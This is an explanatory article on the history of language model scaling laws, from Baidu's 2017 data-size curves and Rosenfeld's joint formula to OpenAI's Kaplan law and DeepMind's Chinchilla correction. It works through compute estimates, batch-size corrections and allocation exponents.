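# Language model scaling laws from Baidu's 2017 measurements to the Chinchilla correction of 2022

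## What a scaling law measures and what the allocation question asks

A scaling law, in machine learning, is an empirical formula that predicts a model's error from the resources that went into it. For a language model, these are the model's size, the amount of training text, and the computation used in training. Laboratories can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they use scaling laws fitted to much smaller models to choose its size and amount of text beforehand. In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a law that favoured putting most extra computation into a larger model. In March 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a different one, under which the model and its training text should grow at the same rate. By DeepMind's estimate, the best-known large models from the period between the two papers were too big for their computing budgets.

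### Parameters, tokens and loss

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one, drawn from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.

Scaling laws predict a language model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text. The loss on a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is 0 when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The model's loss is the average of these values over a long text, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

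A model that spreads its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens has a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.373 nats. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists this as the starting loss for DeepMind's experiments. No model can reach zero, because text is not fully predictable. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), estimated the floor for their data at 1.69 nats, or a typical probability of about 18 per cent on the right token. A model with a billion parameters already gets within a nat of that floor, so the arguments in this field are often about hundredths of a nat.

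### Why training costs about 6ND

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and C stands for the number of FLOPs in a training run. Nearly all of a model's parameters sit in matrices. When a token passes through, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs about 2N FLOPs per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how the loss would change if each parameter changed a little. That takes two matrix products for every one in the forward pass: one gives the derivatives for the parameters themselves, and the other carries derivatives back to the layer before. So the backward pass costs 4N more. This is the derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook from Google DeepMind, and over D tokens it gives

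C ≈ 6ND.

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs. The OpenAI paper measures compute in PF-days. One PF-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs, the number of operations a machine running at 10^15 operations per second performs in a day, so the same training run takes about 1.4 PF-days.

The 6ND formula leaves out part of the computation for attention, the operation by which a transformer (the standard design for language models) relates each token to the ones before it. This hardly mattered at the text lengths used at the time. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated the full amount of computation for six models with between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were between 0.99 and 1.10 times the formula's estimate.

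But that check depends on what N includes. Every model has an embedding table, with one row of numbers per vocabulary item, and an output layer that turns the model's internal state into a score for each item. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) left these out of both N and C because the trends came out cleaner. The DeepMind group included them. The choice makes little difference for a model with a billion parameters, but one of the small models in the OpenAI experiments, with two layers and a width of 128, has about 0.4 million parameters without its embeddings and about 7 million with them.

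### Power laws and their exponents

A power law for model size has the form L = k/N^α, where L is the loss, N is the model size, and k and α are constants. Taking logarithms gives ln L = ln k − α ln N. On a graph with logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten, the law is a straight line with slope −α, so a larger α means a steeper line.

Kaplan and colleagues measured α ≈ 0.076 for models with plenty of data. Their fit gives 4.02 nats at 1 million parameters, 3.37 at 10 million, 2.83 at 100 million and 2.38 at 1 billion. Each tenfold increase takes 16 per cent off whatever loss is left, and a doubling takes off 5 per cent. To halve the loss, one would need a model about 9,000 times larger. (This is what a small exponent means in practice. The progress is very reliable and very expensive.)

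The straight line covers only the middle of the curve. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), the first broad study of the subject, came from a team at the Chinese company Baidu and sketched the whole curve for a growing dataset. The curve starts flat, where there is too little data to do better than guessing. It then follows a power law, and it flattens again as it nears the error that no amount of data removes. A formula that includes a floor on the error, as DeepMind's does, bends on logarithmic axes. The OpenAI fits had no floor, although the group accepted that their trends must level off eventually.

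### Batches, steps and the learning rate

A run's final loss depends on how the researchers trained the model as well as on N and D, and much of the later dispute is about the effect of those training choices.

At each training step, the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, takes a batch of text, computes the direction in which small changes would most reduce the loss on that batch (the gradient), and moves the parameters slightly in that direction. The number of tokens processed is the batch size B, in tokens, times the number of steps S, so the training compute is also about 6NBS. OpenAI's default was 250,000 steps with a batch of 524,288 tokens, or about 131 billion tokens in total.

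A batch gives only a noisy estimate of the true gradient, and the variance of the noise falls in proportion to 1/B. When batches are small, doubling B nearly halves the number of steps and uses almost no extra text. When batches are very large, the estimate is already good and most of the extra text is wasted. The critical batch size is the boundary between the two. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) found that a run at the critical size needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data to reach a given loss. At four times the critical size, it needs 1.25 times the minimum steps but five times the minimum data. Reaching the same loss can therefore take very different amounts of computation depending on the batch size, and the OpenAI group had to correct their figures for this. They treated the critical size as depending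 only on the loss. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (Zhang, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) later separated the effects of model size and data size and found that the critical size grows mainly with the data.

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each step. Researchers usually raise it from near zero over the first steps (the warmup) and then let it decay. In most of the OpenAI runs it rose for 3,000 steps and then fell to zero along a cosine curve. The decay brings some of the improvement late in the run, so losses measured in the middle of long runs make short training look worse than it is. For example, the learning rate is still high 20 billion tokens into a run planned for 130 billion. A run planned to end at 20 billion tokens would have reached a lower loss on the same text with the same computation. Hoffmann and colleagues found clearly worse results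 when the planned decay was more than 25 per cent longer than the actual run, and they attributed the OpenAI result partly to this effect.

### The allocation problem

A laboratory typically knows how many chips it has and for how long, so its compute budget C is fixed. Because C ≈ 6ND, choosing N also determines D. The problem is to choose the pair that minimises the loss L(N, D) for that budget.

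DeepMind's fitted formula predicts the final loss for different ways of dividing 1.2 × 10^20 FLOPs between model size and training data. A model with 0.1 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens reaches 2.75 nats, one with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens reaches 2.58, and one with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 billion tokens reaches 2.87. The first model is too small to make good use of so much text, and the last has too little text for its size. A plot of final loss against N at a fixed C is called an IsoFLOP curve. It is valley-shaped, and its lowest point is the compute-optimal point.

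The loss changes little near its minimum, however. The same formula puts the minimum near 0.7 billion parameters, and the loss of the model with 1 billion is only about 0.005 nats higher. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by roughly 0.02 nats between runs that differ only in their random starting point. They also calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs at most 20 per cent more computation to reach the same loss. A moderate misallocation at one budget therefore does little harm and is hard to notice, but it causes problems when extrapolated to other budgets.

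To extrapolate, researchers find the best N and D at several budgets and fit power laws, N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b. The exponents add up to 1, since the product ND has to grow in step with C. (They describe how the best size moves with the budget. They are not slopes of the loss, as α was.) If the loss has the form

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the floor and here B is just a constant, then at the bottom of the valley a 1 per cent increase in N must gain exactly what a 1 per cent cut in D loses. That condition is αA/N^α = βB/D^β, and from it follow a = β/(α+β) and b = α/(α+β). Equal exponents mean equal growth. To get a = 0.73 out of this formula, β would have to be 2.7 times α. Extra text would have to drive down its share of the error so quickly that a growing model needed very little more of it.

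The allocation problem appeared in print before either law. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) posed it in reverse. They looked for the smallest product of model size and data that reaches a given error, and found it with the same kind of formula.

The Kaplan law has a ≈ 0.73 and b ≈ 0.27, and the Chinchilla law (named after the model DeepMind trained to test it) has both near 0.5. With ten times the computation, the Kaplan law gives a model 5.4 times as large, trained on 1.9 times as much data, while the Chinchilla law increases both by a factor of 3.2. The gap widens with each further factor of ten. Published versions round the Kaplan figures differently, to 5 and 2 or to 5.5 and 1.8.

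| Growth in computation | Model, a = 0.73 | Data, b = 0.27 | Model and data, a = b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts the Kaplan law to N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 parameters and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27 tokens, with C in FLOPs. At 10^20 FLOPs, this gives 1.4 billion parameters and 12 billion tokens. At 10^21, it gives 7.7 billion parameters and 22 billion tokens. If both had grown by the same factor from their values at 10^20, they would have reached 4.5 billion parameters and 37 billion tokens.

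The value of a depends on how N is defined. For spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses, *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) gets 0.75 when N excludes embeddings and 0.56 when it includes them, from the same runs. The rule of thumb from the Chinchilla law, about 20 tokens per parameter, is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A company that expects to run its model for millions of users also has to consider the cost of running it, and may well prefer a smaller model.

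### Three questions with similar-looking answers

Several exponents in this literature measure different things but happen to be near 0.7, so they are easy to confuse.

A data-size learning curve shows how loss falls as the dataset grows, if every dataset gets a model large enough to exploit it. Each point is a separate, fully trained model, so the curve differs from one that tracks loss during a single training run. For word-level language models, Hestness and colleagues found a slope of −0.066, which means that doubling the data reduces the loss by between 4 and 5 per cent.

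In the Baidu experiments, the best model size for a dataset grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the amount of data, so a model 8 times larger went with about 20 times the data. Kaplan and colleagues asked how much data a model needs to avoid overfitting, which means learning accidental patterns in the training text that do not carry over to new text. They found that D ∝ N^0.74, so a model 8 times larger needs only about 5 times the data, and noted that this ran opposite to Baidu's finding. Neither result accounts for a limit on computation, because the researchers trained for as long as it helped.

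The allocation question is how to divide a fixed compute budget C between model size N and training data D. With C fixed, training longer requires a smaller model. The Kaplan law implies D ∝ N^0.37, so a model 8 times larger gets just over twice the data. Under the Chinchilla law it gets 8 times the data. The OpenAI paper has an exponent of 0.74 for how data grows with model size when there is no budget, and a separate exponent of 0.73 for how model size grows with computation. The Baidu result also favours data, but it concerns dataset size without a compute budget, so it should not be read as an early version of DeepMind's correction.

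### Four dates

The Baidu group posted their measurements in December 2017, and Rosenfeld and colleagues posted their joint formula for model size and data in September 2019. The Kaplan law followed in January 2020 and the Chinchilla law in March 2022. A formula of the right kind already existed when the Kaplan law came out, and someone could have analysed OpenAI's runs differently or repeated them at small scale with better settings. It is therefore unclear how much of the 26-month gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws was due to the cost of DeepMind's experiments, in which it trained more than 400 models to find its law and then one of 70 billion parameters to test it.

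## Measuring error against dataset size, 2001 to 2019

Before researchers fitted scaling laws relating error to computation, they plotted error against the amount of training data. In Baidu's 2017 study, the broadest of these efforts, Hestness and colleagues cite three earlier curves, one each for text, speech and images. The shape of such a curve depends a good deal on whether the model may grow with the dataset and, if it does, whether researchers readjust the training settings.

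### Three earlier curves

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, wanted to improve Microsoft's grammar checker and had to decide whether to work on algorithms or collect more text. They tested how well programs could choose between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the right answers, so labelled examples were free. They gathered a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used on the problem, and trained four simple learners on growing portions of it. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the corpus size and showed no sign of levelling off at a billion words. Going from a million words to a billion raised accuracy on "then" and "than" from 96.2 to 98.8 per cent, which removed two thirds of the errors. On "among" and "between", accuracy rose from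 81.8 to 90.2 per cent, which removed a little under half.

*Deep Speech 2* (2015) describes a Baidu speech recogniser, and its first author, Dario Amodei, later co-wrote OpenAI's scaling paper. The team trained a model with 68 million parameters on random samples of between 120 and 12,000 hours of transcribed English. The share of wrong words fell from 29.2 per cent at 120 hours to 13.8 at 1,200 and 8.5 at 12,000. The team called this a power law, with about 40 per cent fewer errors for each tenfold increase in data. The second tenfold increase fits that description, but the first cut errors by 53 per cent. The proportional improvement therefore shrank as the data grew, as one would expect when the model stays the same size, although a minimum achievable error would have the same effect.

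The third curve comes from Google. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, trained an image network on 10, 30, 100 and 300 million pictures and then adapted each version to tasks such as locating objects in photographs. They concluded that performance grows with the logarithm of the data, which Hestness and colleagues found curious. Over such a short range, though, a logarithm and a power law are nearly the same thing. The score for locating objects, out of 100, was 31.9 with 30 million pictures and 36.8 with 300 million. If the growth is logarithmic, another tenfold increase adds the same 4.9 points and gives 41.7. If the shortfall from 100 follows a power law, the result is 41.3. Nobody could choose between those from four points. (The logarithm can't hold forever, since it would eventually take the score past 100.)

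Sun and colleagues thought their results understated the value of data, a caveat that bears directly on the later dispute. They had based their training schedules on experience with a million images, and they could not search for better settings because a single run over the full set took two months on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). They also found that bigger networks gained more from the extra images, and suspected that an earlier study's results had plateaued at 100 million images mainly because its networks were too small.

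### Baidu's procedure

Hestness and colleagues let both the model and its settings change with the data. They followed roughly the same steps for every task:

1. They chose an architecture with record or near-record results on a large dataset, reproduced those results, and then removed techniques such as weight decay, which restrain a model from fitting its training data too closely.
2. They shuffled the dataset and cut it into shards, each about twice the size of the last, so that the series covered a factor of 100 to 1,000. A single validation set, with no examples in common with any shard, served to score every model.
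3. On the smallest shard, they trained versions with different numbers of layers and units and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.
4. For each larger shard, they projected a range of plausible sizes from the previous winner, trained candidates from that range, and again kept the best. In most cases they also searched over batch sizes and learning rates, and they sometimes repeated runs from a new random starting point.
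5. They plotted the winners' errors against shard size on logarithmic axes and fitted a power law.

Every point on such a curve is the best result of a search, so producing the curve takes a lot of computation. The whole study took about 50 years of GPU time. The longest runs lasted six weeks, and in every task the team hit the limits of its machines on the largest datasets, most often because a GPU ran out of memory.

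The word-level language models began to drift above the line once the shards reached 10 per cent of the corpus, and the character-level models at 2 per cent. The team took this as a sign of bad settings and retuned the models in step 4. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap, and the retuned word models landed on the line or just above it.

This is somewhat circular, because a team that tunes harder only when a point misses the line will get straighter data than one that tunes every point equally. Whether or not the line is perfectly straight, settings that suit a small dataset can make a large one look less useful than it is. OpenAI later used one standard set of training settings for most of its runs.

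### The slopes

Hestness and colleagues found power laws in all four fields they tried, with very different exponents.

| Task | Error measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ImageNet) | Wrong first guesses | −0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 10 times |
| German-to-English translation | Wrong tokens | −0.128 | 225 times |
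| Language model, characters | Loss per character | about −0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Language model, words | Loss per word | −0.066 | 36,000 times |

The last column is calculated from the exponents and assumes that the line continues, which it cannot do indefinitely for language. The rows are only loosely comparable, because the exponent depends on the measure of error. The same image models have an exponent of −0.309 if only the first guess counts and −0.488 if any of five guesses can be right. Still, every slope in the table is shallower than the −0.5 or −1 that theory predicted at the time, and language has the shallowest.

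The power law also holds only above a minimum dataset size. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the image models did no better than guessing.

The translation experiments show how much the exponent depends on what the researchers hold fixed. The team first trained two models of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on every shard. Each model's error followed a power law plus a constant, where the constant is the error at which the model runs out of capacity. The exponents were −0.360 and −0.300. When the team then took the best model for each shard, the flattening largely disappeared, but the line was much less steep, with an exponent of −0.128. Both results are correct, but they measure different things, so their exponents can't be compared directly. The same is true of exponents from a formula with a constant, like DeepMind's, and from a power law without one,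 like OpenAI's.

### Architecture moves the line and leaves its slope alone

In the power law L = k/D^β, k sets the height of the line on logarithmic axes and β sets its slope. Hestness and colleagues found that changing the architecture or optimiser changed k but barely changed β.

Most of the Baidu team's word models were LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that reads text one word at a time and updates an internal state. Going from two layers to four made the results about 1.5 per cent worse at every dataset size. A recurrent highway network, which does several rounds of processing per word, had nearly the same exponent as the LSTMs (−0.070 against −0.066). For character models, the team compared plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter. Adam lowered the whole error curve by about 5 per cent, while the exponent went from −0.094 to −0.095.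 Two speech recognisers with quite different designs had exponents of −0.299 and −0.296.

Loss falls so slowly with dataset size that, at an exponent of −0.094, a 5 per cent lower loss is equivalent to about 1.7 times as much text. That factor stays the same however large the dataset gets. If that holds generally, researchers can compare architectures on small datasets and expect the ranking to carry over to larger ones. Hestness and colleagues suggested this, but warned that the dataset must be large enough for models to do better than guessing, and that it can be hard to tell whether it is.

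All the language models in the study were recurrent, not transformers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the two types much later and found that LSTMs seem to have significantly different scaling exponents from transformers, whereas changes to transformers since 2017 hardly affect the scaling. So Baidu's rule looks sound for variations within a family of models, but it apparently did not hold across the largest change of architecture in the period. The broader idea, that the slope comes mostly from the data, still stands. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the theory, lists it as an empirical regularity that current theory only partly explains.

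### How fast the best model grows

The search on each shard also gives the size of the best model. For two-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks predicting words, that size grew as N ∝ D^0.69. The exponent was 0.57 for images and between 0.78 and 0.92 for characters. Hestness and colleagues also estimated an exponent of about 0.72 for two of the learners in Banko and Brill's paper, whose stored representations had grown with the corpus.

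All of these are below 1, so the data has to grow faster than the model. Intuitively, 1 should be the upper limit, because a model that grew as fast as its dataset could simply store the dataset.

The size exponents, however, are less stable than the error slopes. Switching the character models to Adam barely changed how their loss fell with data, but it raised the size exponent from 0.78 to 0.92, and the best models had roughly 8 to 11 times as many parameters. The exponent was also higher for the four-layer LSTMs (0.78) than for the two-layer ones (0.69). The amount of data a model needs therefore depends partly on the training method.

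Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite. They note the disagreement in one sentence and don't try to explain it. The results surely differ partly because Baidu looked for the best model for a given dataset, while OpenAI looked for enough data for a given model.

Another part of the explanation may be how they counted parameters. In a later paper, Baidu researchers put the size of a word-level LSTM at about 8h²l + 2hv, where h is the width, l the number of layers and v the vocabulary size. The second term covers the embedding table and output layer, which OpenAI left out. With two layers and the 10,000-word vocabulary of the 2017 experiments, that term is larger than the first until the width reaches 1,250. If the 2017 counts included it, the recurrent part of the smaller models was growing much faster than D^0.69. This can't be the full explanation, because the character models had a vocabulary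 of only 98 symbols and their size still grew more slowly than the data.

These results don't show how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. Suppose that on some shard a model with 100 million parameters narrowly beats one with 50 million. Baidu's procedure records 100 million as the right size. But the smaller model uses half as much computation per token, so with the same total it could have processed twice as much text, and it might well have won. The search can't test this because it limits every candidate to the text in its shard, and it doesn't account for the larger model's extra computation.

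If each model makes the same number of passes through its data, C grows as D^1.69, which gives allocation exponents of a ≈ 0.41 and b ≈ 0.59. These would favour data even more than the Chinchilla law does. But they only describe how compute grows across the combinations of model and dataset size that Baidu used, and Baidu's procedure does not ensure that those combinations minimise compute.

### Baidu's forecast of what better models would cost

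Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), three Baidu researchers, used these curves to make a forecast in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*. They set ambitious error targets for five tasks, drawing on advice from specialists and published estimates of the lowest possible error. For word-level language models, the target was to cut error from 3.37 nats per word to 2.48, close to an estimate of the entropy of English. They then calculated how much data each target would require, how large a model that data would require, and how long one pass through the data would take on a single chip similar to the best GPUs then on sale.

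| Task | Growth in data | Growth in model | Projected parameters | One pass on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 33 times | 6.6 times | 0.7 billion | 93 days |
| Image classification | 81 times | 12 times | 0.7 billion | 84 days |
| Language model, words | 100 times | 23 times | 23.8 billion | about 84 years |
| Translation | 750 times | 90 times | 18.9 billion | about 44 years |
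| Language model, characters | 971 times | 456 times | 146 billion | about 9,600 years |

The word-level model would have had 23.8 billion parameters and trained on 77 billion words of text. To bring one pass through that text down to about a week, the three researchers had to assume a version of the model that needed less computation and 2,048 chips, with each copy of the model split across four chips.

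The forecast includes computation only as the last step. The target error determines D, D determines N, and N and D together determine the computation required. The researchers did not ask whether another pair of N and D could reach 2.48 nats with less computation, though they had most of what they needed to do so. When they profiled a character model that reads 150 characters at a time, they measured 900 FLOPs per parameter, or 6 per parameter per character, which matches the familiar estimate of training compute, C ≈ 6ND.

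Baidu's 2017 measurements did not provide a formula for the loss of a model that is too small or too large for its dataset. The search for the best model size must have produced many such models, since every rejected candidate was either too small or too large. But apart from a few curves for models of fixed size, the 2017 paper concentrates on the best models.

### A formula for both model size and data

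Rosenfeld and colleagues filled this gap in 2019 by deliberately training the poorly matched models. For each of nine datasets, six of images and three of text, they resized a standard model in steps of a factor of four, mostly by changing its width, and repeatedly halved the dataset. They then trained 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data size per dataset. The largest text experiment used up to 100 million words from Wikipedia and transformers with about 10,000 to 41 million parameters, not counting word embeddings.

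They noticed that when either N or D grows alone, the error falls as a power law and then levels off at a height that depends on the other. The simplest expression that behaves this way in both directions is a sum,

x = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

and this is the form that DeepMind fitted to its own runs in 2022. Rosenfeld and colleagues also wanted to cover the region where a model can only guess, so they wrapped the sum in a second function, equivalent to

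L = L₀ · x / √(x² + η²),

where L₀ is the error from guessing and η is a fitted constant. When x is much larger than η, the fraction is close to 1 and the model is guessing. When x is much smaller than η, L is proportional to x and the power laws take over. They chose the wrapper for convenience and had no theory behind it.

With at most six free parameters, the formula matched the measured errors to within 1 per cent on average in cross-validation, in which the researchers fitted the formula to some of the measured errors and tested it on the rest. They also tested extrapolation, which was harder. For ImageNet, they fitted the formula only to runs with at most a sixteenth of the full model size and an eighth of the data, then predicted the errors of all the larger runs. The predictions were off by 4.5 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 4.7. In a similar test on the Wikipedia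 text, they were off by 0.5 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

An error of 1.7 per cent is impressively small for predicting the loss, but finding the minimum of an IsoFLOP curve requires more precision. On a loss of 4 nats, that error is about 0.07 nats, while the losses of models on either side of the compute-optimal size can differ by less than 0.01 nats. Fitting a smooth curve through many runs averages out some of this scatter, but small systematic errors would remain and could easily move the minimum.

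Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote down the condition for the combination of N and D that needs the least compute, but they did not use it to calculate a and b. Their published exponents are enough to do so. For the transformer on Wikipedia text, α is 0.56 and β is 0.74, so a = β/(α+β) ≈ 0.57 and b ≈ 0.43. These values are much closer to the Chinchilla law than to the Kaplan law, which appeared four months after the exponents were published.

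That estimate doesn't deserve too much weight, because the same calculation for their LSTMs, on two much smaller collections of text, gives a ≈ 0.70 and a ≈ 0.82. Anyone who had done this calculation in 2019 would have had three estimates between 0.57 and 0.82, from models with at most 41 million parameters, and no good reason to trust the first over the others. The fits could have shown that a was an open question and that a grid of small runs was a reasonable way to estimate it.

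The training settings are another reason for caution. Rosenfeld and colleagues thought Baidu's search was impractical to repeat at large scale, so they held every setting constant across sizes and listed this as a limitation. They avoided one problem in the image experiments by defining the learning-rate schedule in passes through the dataset, so a run on less data got a shorter schedule that still ran to its end.

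In their OpenAI paper, Kaplan and colleagues cite both Baidu papers as perhaps the closest to their own and note that Rosenfeld and colleagues had fitted a similar formula in terms of model size and data. They add in a footnote that a paper by Rosenfeld's group, with similar predictions, came out only after the OpenAI work was complete.

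## The 2020 OpenAI experiments and the advice to favour larger models

Kaplan and colleagues published their results on 23 January 2020. The Baidu group and Rosenfeld's group had measured only the finished model's error in each training run. The OpenAI team logged the loss throughout each run and treated every point as the result of a shorter run that stopped there. One run per model size therefore gave them a loss at every compute budget up to that of the full run. This method let them study the allocation problem with little compute, but nearly all the short runs used to fit the Kaplan law were the early parts of longer runs.

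### One long run for each model

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting embeddings. They used WebText2, a collection of 20.3 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It contained about 23 billion tokens, of which they held back 660 million for testing.

Most runs used OpenAI's default of 250,000 training steps, with 524,288 tokens per step. The learning rate warmed up over the first 3,000 steps, then followed a single cosine decay to zero. Its peak depended only on the model's size. A run of this length goes through the training text almost six times. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it takes about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 14 PF-days.

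The team could describe a model by its size alone because its shape hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. This worked only if the team left the embeddings out of the parameter count, N. When it included them, models of different depths fell on different lines in a plot of loss against N.

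The compute estimate left out the output layer too. For a network with 768 parameters by OpenAI's count (one layer of width 8), the formula gives about 1,500 FLOPs per token for the forward pass, but the output layer needs another 800,000.

### The fitted laws

Kaplan and colleagues fitted separate formulas to different kinds of training run, so the exponent for a given quantity differs slightly between formulas.

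| Law | Runs behind it | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| L(N) | Models of many sizes, trained nearly to convergence on all the text | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 |
| L(D) | One large model on subsets of the text, stopped when test loss no longer fell | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 |
| L(N, D) | Many sizes on many subsets, stopped in the same way | [(6.4 × 10^13 / N)^(0.076/0.103) + 1.8 × 10^13 / D]^0.103 |
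| L(N, S) | Learning curves of many sizes on all the text | (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S_min)^0.76 |

S_min is the number of steps a run would have needed with very large batches, which is a correction for the fixed batch size.

The evidence is much thinner for data than for model size, because the dataset sizes span a little over two orders of magnitude and the model sizes span six. The large model used to measure L(D) had 36 layers and about 0.7 billion parameters.

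The formula for the loss, L(N, D), combines the laws for model size N and dataset size D. The loss depends only on N when D is very large, and only on D when N is very large. The formula fitted well except on the smallest subset of the data, where a single pass through the text took only 40 training steps. If overfitting adds no more than 0.02 nats to the loss, the formula implies that a model needs at least 5,000 × N^0.74 tokens. A model with a billion parameters would need about 23 billion tokens, roughly the whole of WebText2.

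L(N, D) leaves out the compute used in training, so the team had to derive the allocation from L(N, S), which includes the length of training. They fitted this function to every step of the learning curves after the warmup.

### Reading the best size off the curves

The most direct way to find how best to divide computation between model size and data is to plot loss against computation for every model and see which curve is lowest at each budget. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) quotes a fit from one of OpenAI's graphs in which the best model size on the raw curves grew as C^0.88, where C is computation. That leaves an exponent of 0.12 for data, so ten times the computation would have called for only a third more text.

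Kaplan and colleagues did not trust the raw figure, because every model had used the same batch size. Batches of half a million tokens are wastefully large early in training and for small models, whose loss stays high. To correct for the waste, the team used a relation that McCandlish and colleagues had found in 2018,

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1,

where S is the number of steps and E the number of tokens that a run needs to reach some loss, and S_min and E_min are the smallest possible values of each. The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min/S_min. Since E = BS, the relation simplifies to E = E_min(1 + B/B_crit). Computation is proportional to tokens for a given model, so the least computation that could have reached the same loss is

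C_min = C/(1 + B/B_crit).

OpenAI's measurements put the critical batch size at about 2.1 × 10^8/L^4.8 tokens, which means that it doubles each time the loss falls by 13 per cent. With a batch of 524,288 tokens, the correction looks like this:

| Loss reached (nats) | Critical batch size (tokens) | C_min as a share of C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99,000 | 16% |
| 4 | 285,000 | 35% |
| 3 | 1.1 million | 68% |
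| 2.5 | 2.7 million | 84% |

At a given loss, the correction divides every model's computation by the same factor, so the same model still reaches that loss with the least computation, and only its compute figure changes. These figures shrink by a factor of six or more for small runs and hardly at all for large ones. The same growth in model size is therefore spread over a wider range of computation, which lowers the exponent.

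The loss curves give an estimate of how far the exponent for model size against compute should fall from 0.88. The correction lowered the exponent for loss against compute from 0.057 to 0.050, and reducing 0.88 in the same proportion gives 0.77. The published value is 0.73, and the remaining gap probably comes from fitting the trends separately.

(One might ask why the team didn't simply train at the critical batch size in the first place. They answered this in a footnote: the right batch size depends on the loss one is aiming for, so it is a moving target.)

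The correction moved the law towards DeepMind's later result, although the assumption behind it has not held up well. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) agree with Zhang and colleagues that the critical batch size grows with the data rather than the model. They argue that it appears to depend on the loss only when the model size or the ratio of tokens to parameters is held constant. C_min is also an idealisation, because very small batches make the loss worse in practice. Still, the correction seems to have worked. Porian and colleagues trained small models with suitable batch sizes, kept OpenAI's method of counting parameters and its long warmup, and got an exponent of 0.72. They attributed the remaining gap from 0.5 mainly to the counting method and the warmup.

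### Deriving the allocation

Kaplan and colleagues also derived the allocation from the learning-curve formula. Below, S and C are the corrected minimum values, B is the critical batch size, and α_N, α_S and α_B are 0.077, 0.76 and 0.21.

1. The loss is L = (N_c/N)^α_N + (S_c/S)^α_S. The first term is the loss that the model would reach with unlimited training, and the second is the penalty for stopping after S steps.
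2. Since C = 6NBS, the number of steps is S = C/(6NB). Substituting this turns the penalty into (6·S_c·N·B/C)^α_S. For a fixed C, a larger model lowers the first term but raises the penalty, because it leaves fewer steps.
3. At the best N, a small increase in size gains exactly what it costs, so α_N times the first term equals α_S times the penalty. (B depends on the loss, but at the minimum the loss isn't changing, so B can be treated as a constant.) The penalty is therefore 0.077/0.76, or about 10 per cent, of the first term.
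4. Because that percentage is the same at every budget, both terms shrink in proportion to L. This gives N ∝ L^(−1/α_N) and S ∝ L^(−1/α_S), while the batch-size law gives B ∝ L^(−1/α_B).
5. Multiplying the three gives C ∝ L^−(13.0 + 1.3 + 4.8). The share of the growth that goes to the model is 13.0/19.1, so N ∝ C^0.68.

The team reported 0.71, using a slightly different value for one of the exponents, and took its closeness to 0.73 as confirmation. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers come from the same learning curves. It shows that the formula fits those curves well, but not that a model partway through a training run is as good as one from a properly planned short run.

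Most of the extra computation goes to a larger model because the loss falls more slowly with model size than with batch size or the number of training steps. Under the formula, cutting the loss by a tenth takes a model 3.9 times as large, a batch 1.7 times as large and only 15 per cent more steps. This split depends heavily on α_S, the exponent of the penalty for short training. At 0.76, the penalty shrinks quickly as steps are added, so there is little reason to train for longer. The same calculation would give equal growth in model size and data if α_S were about 0.12.

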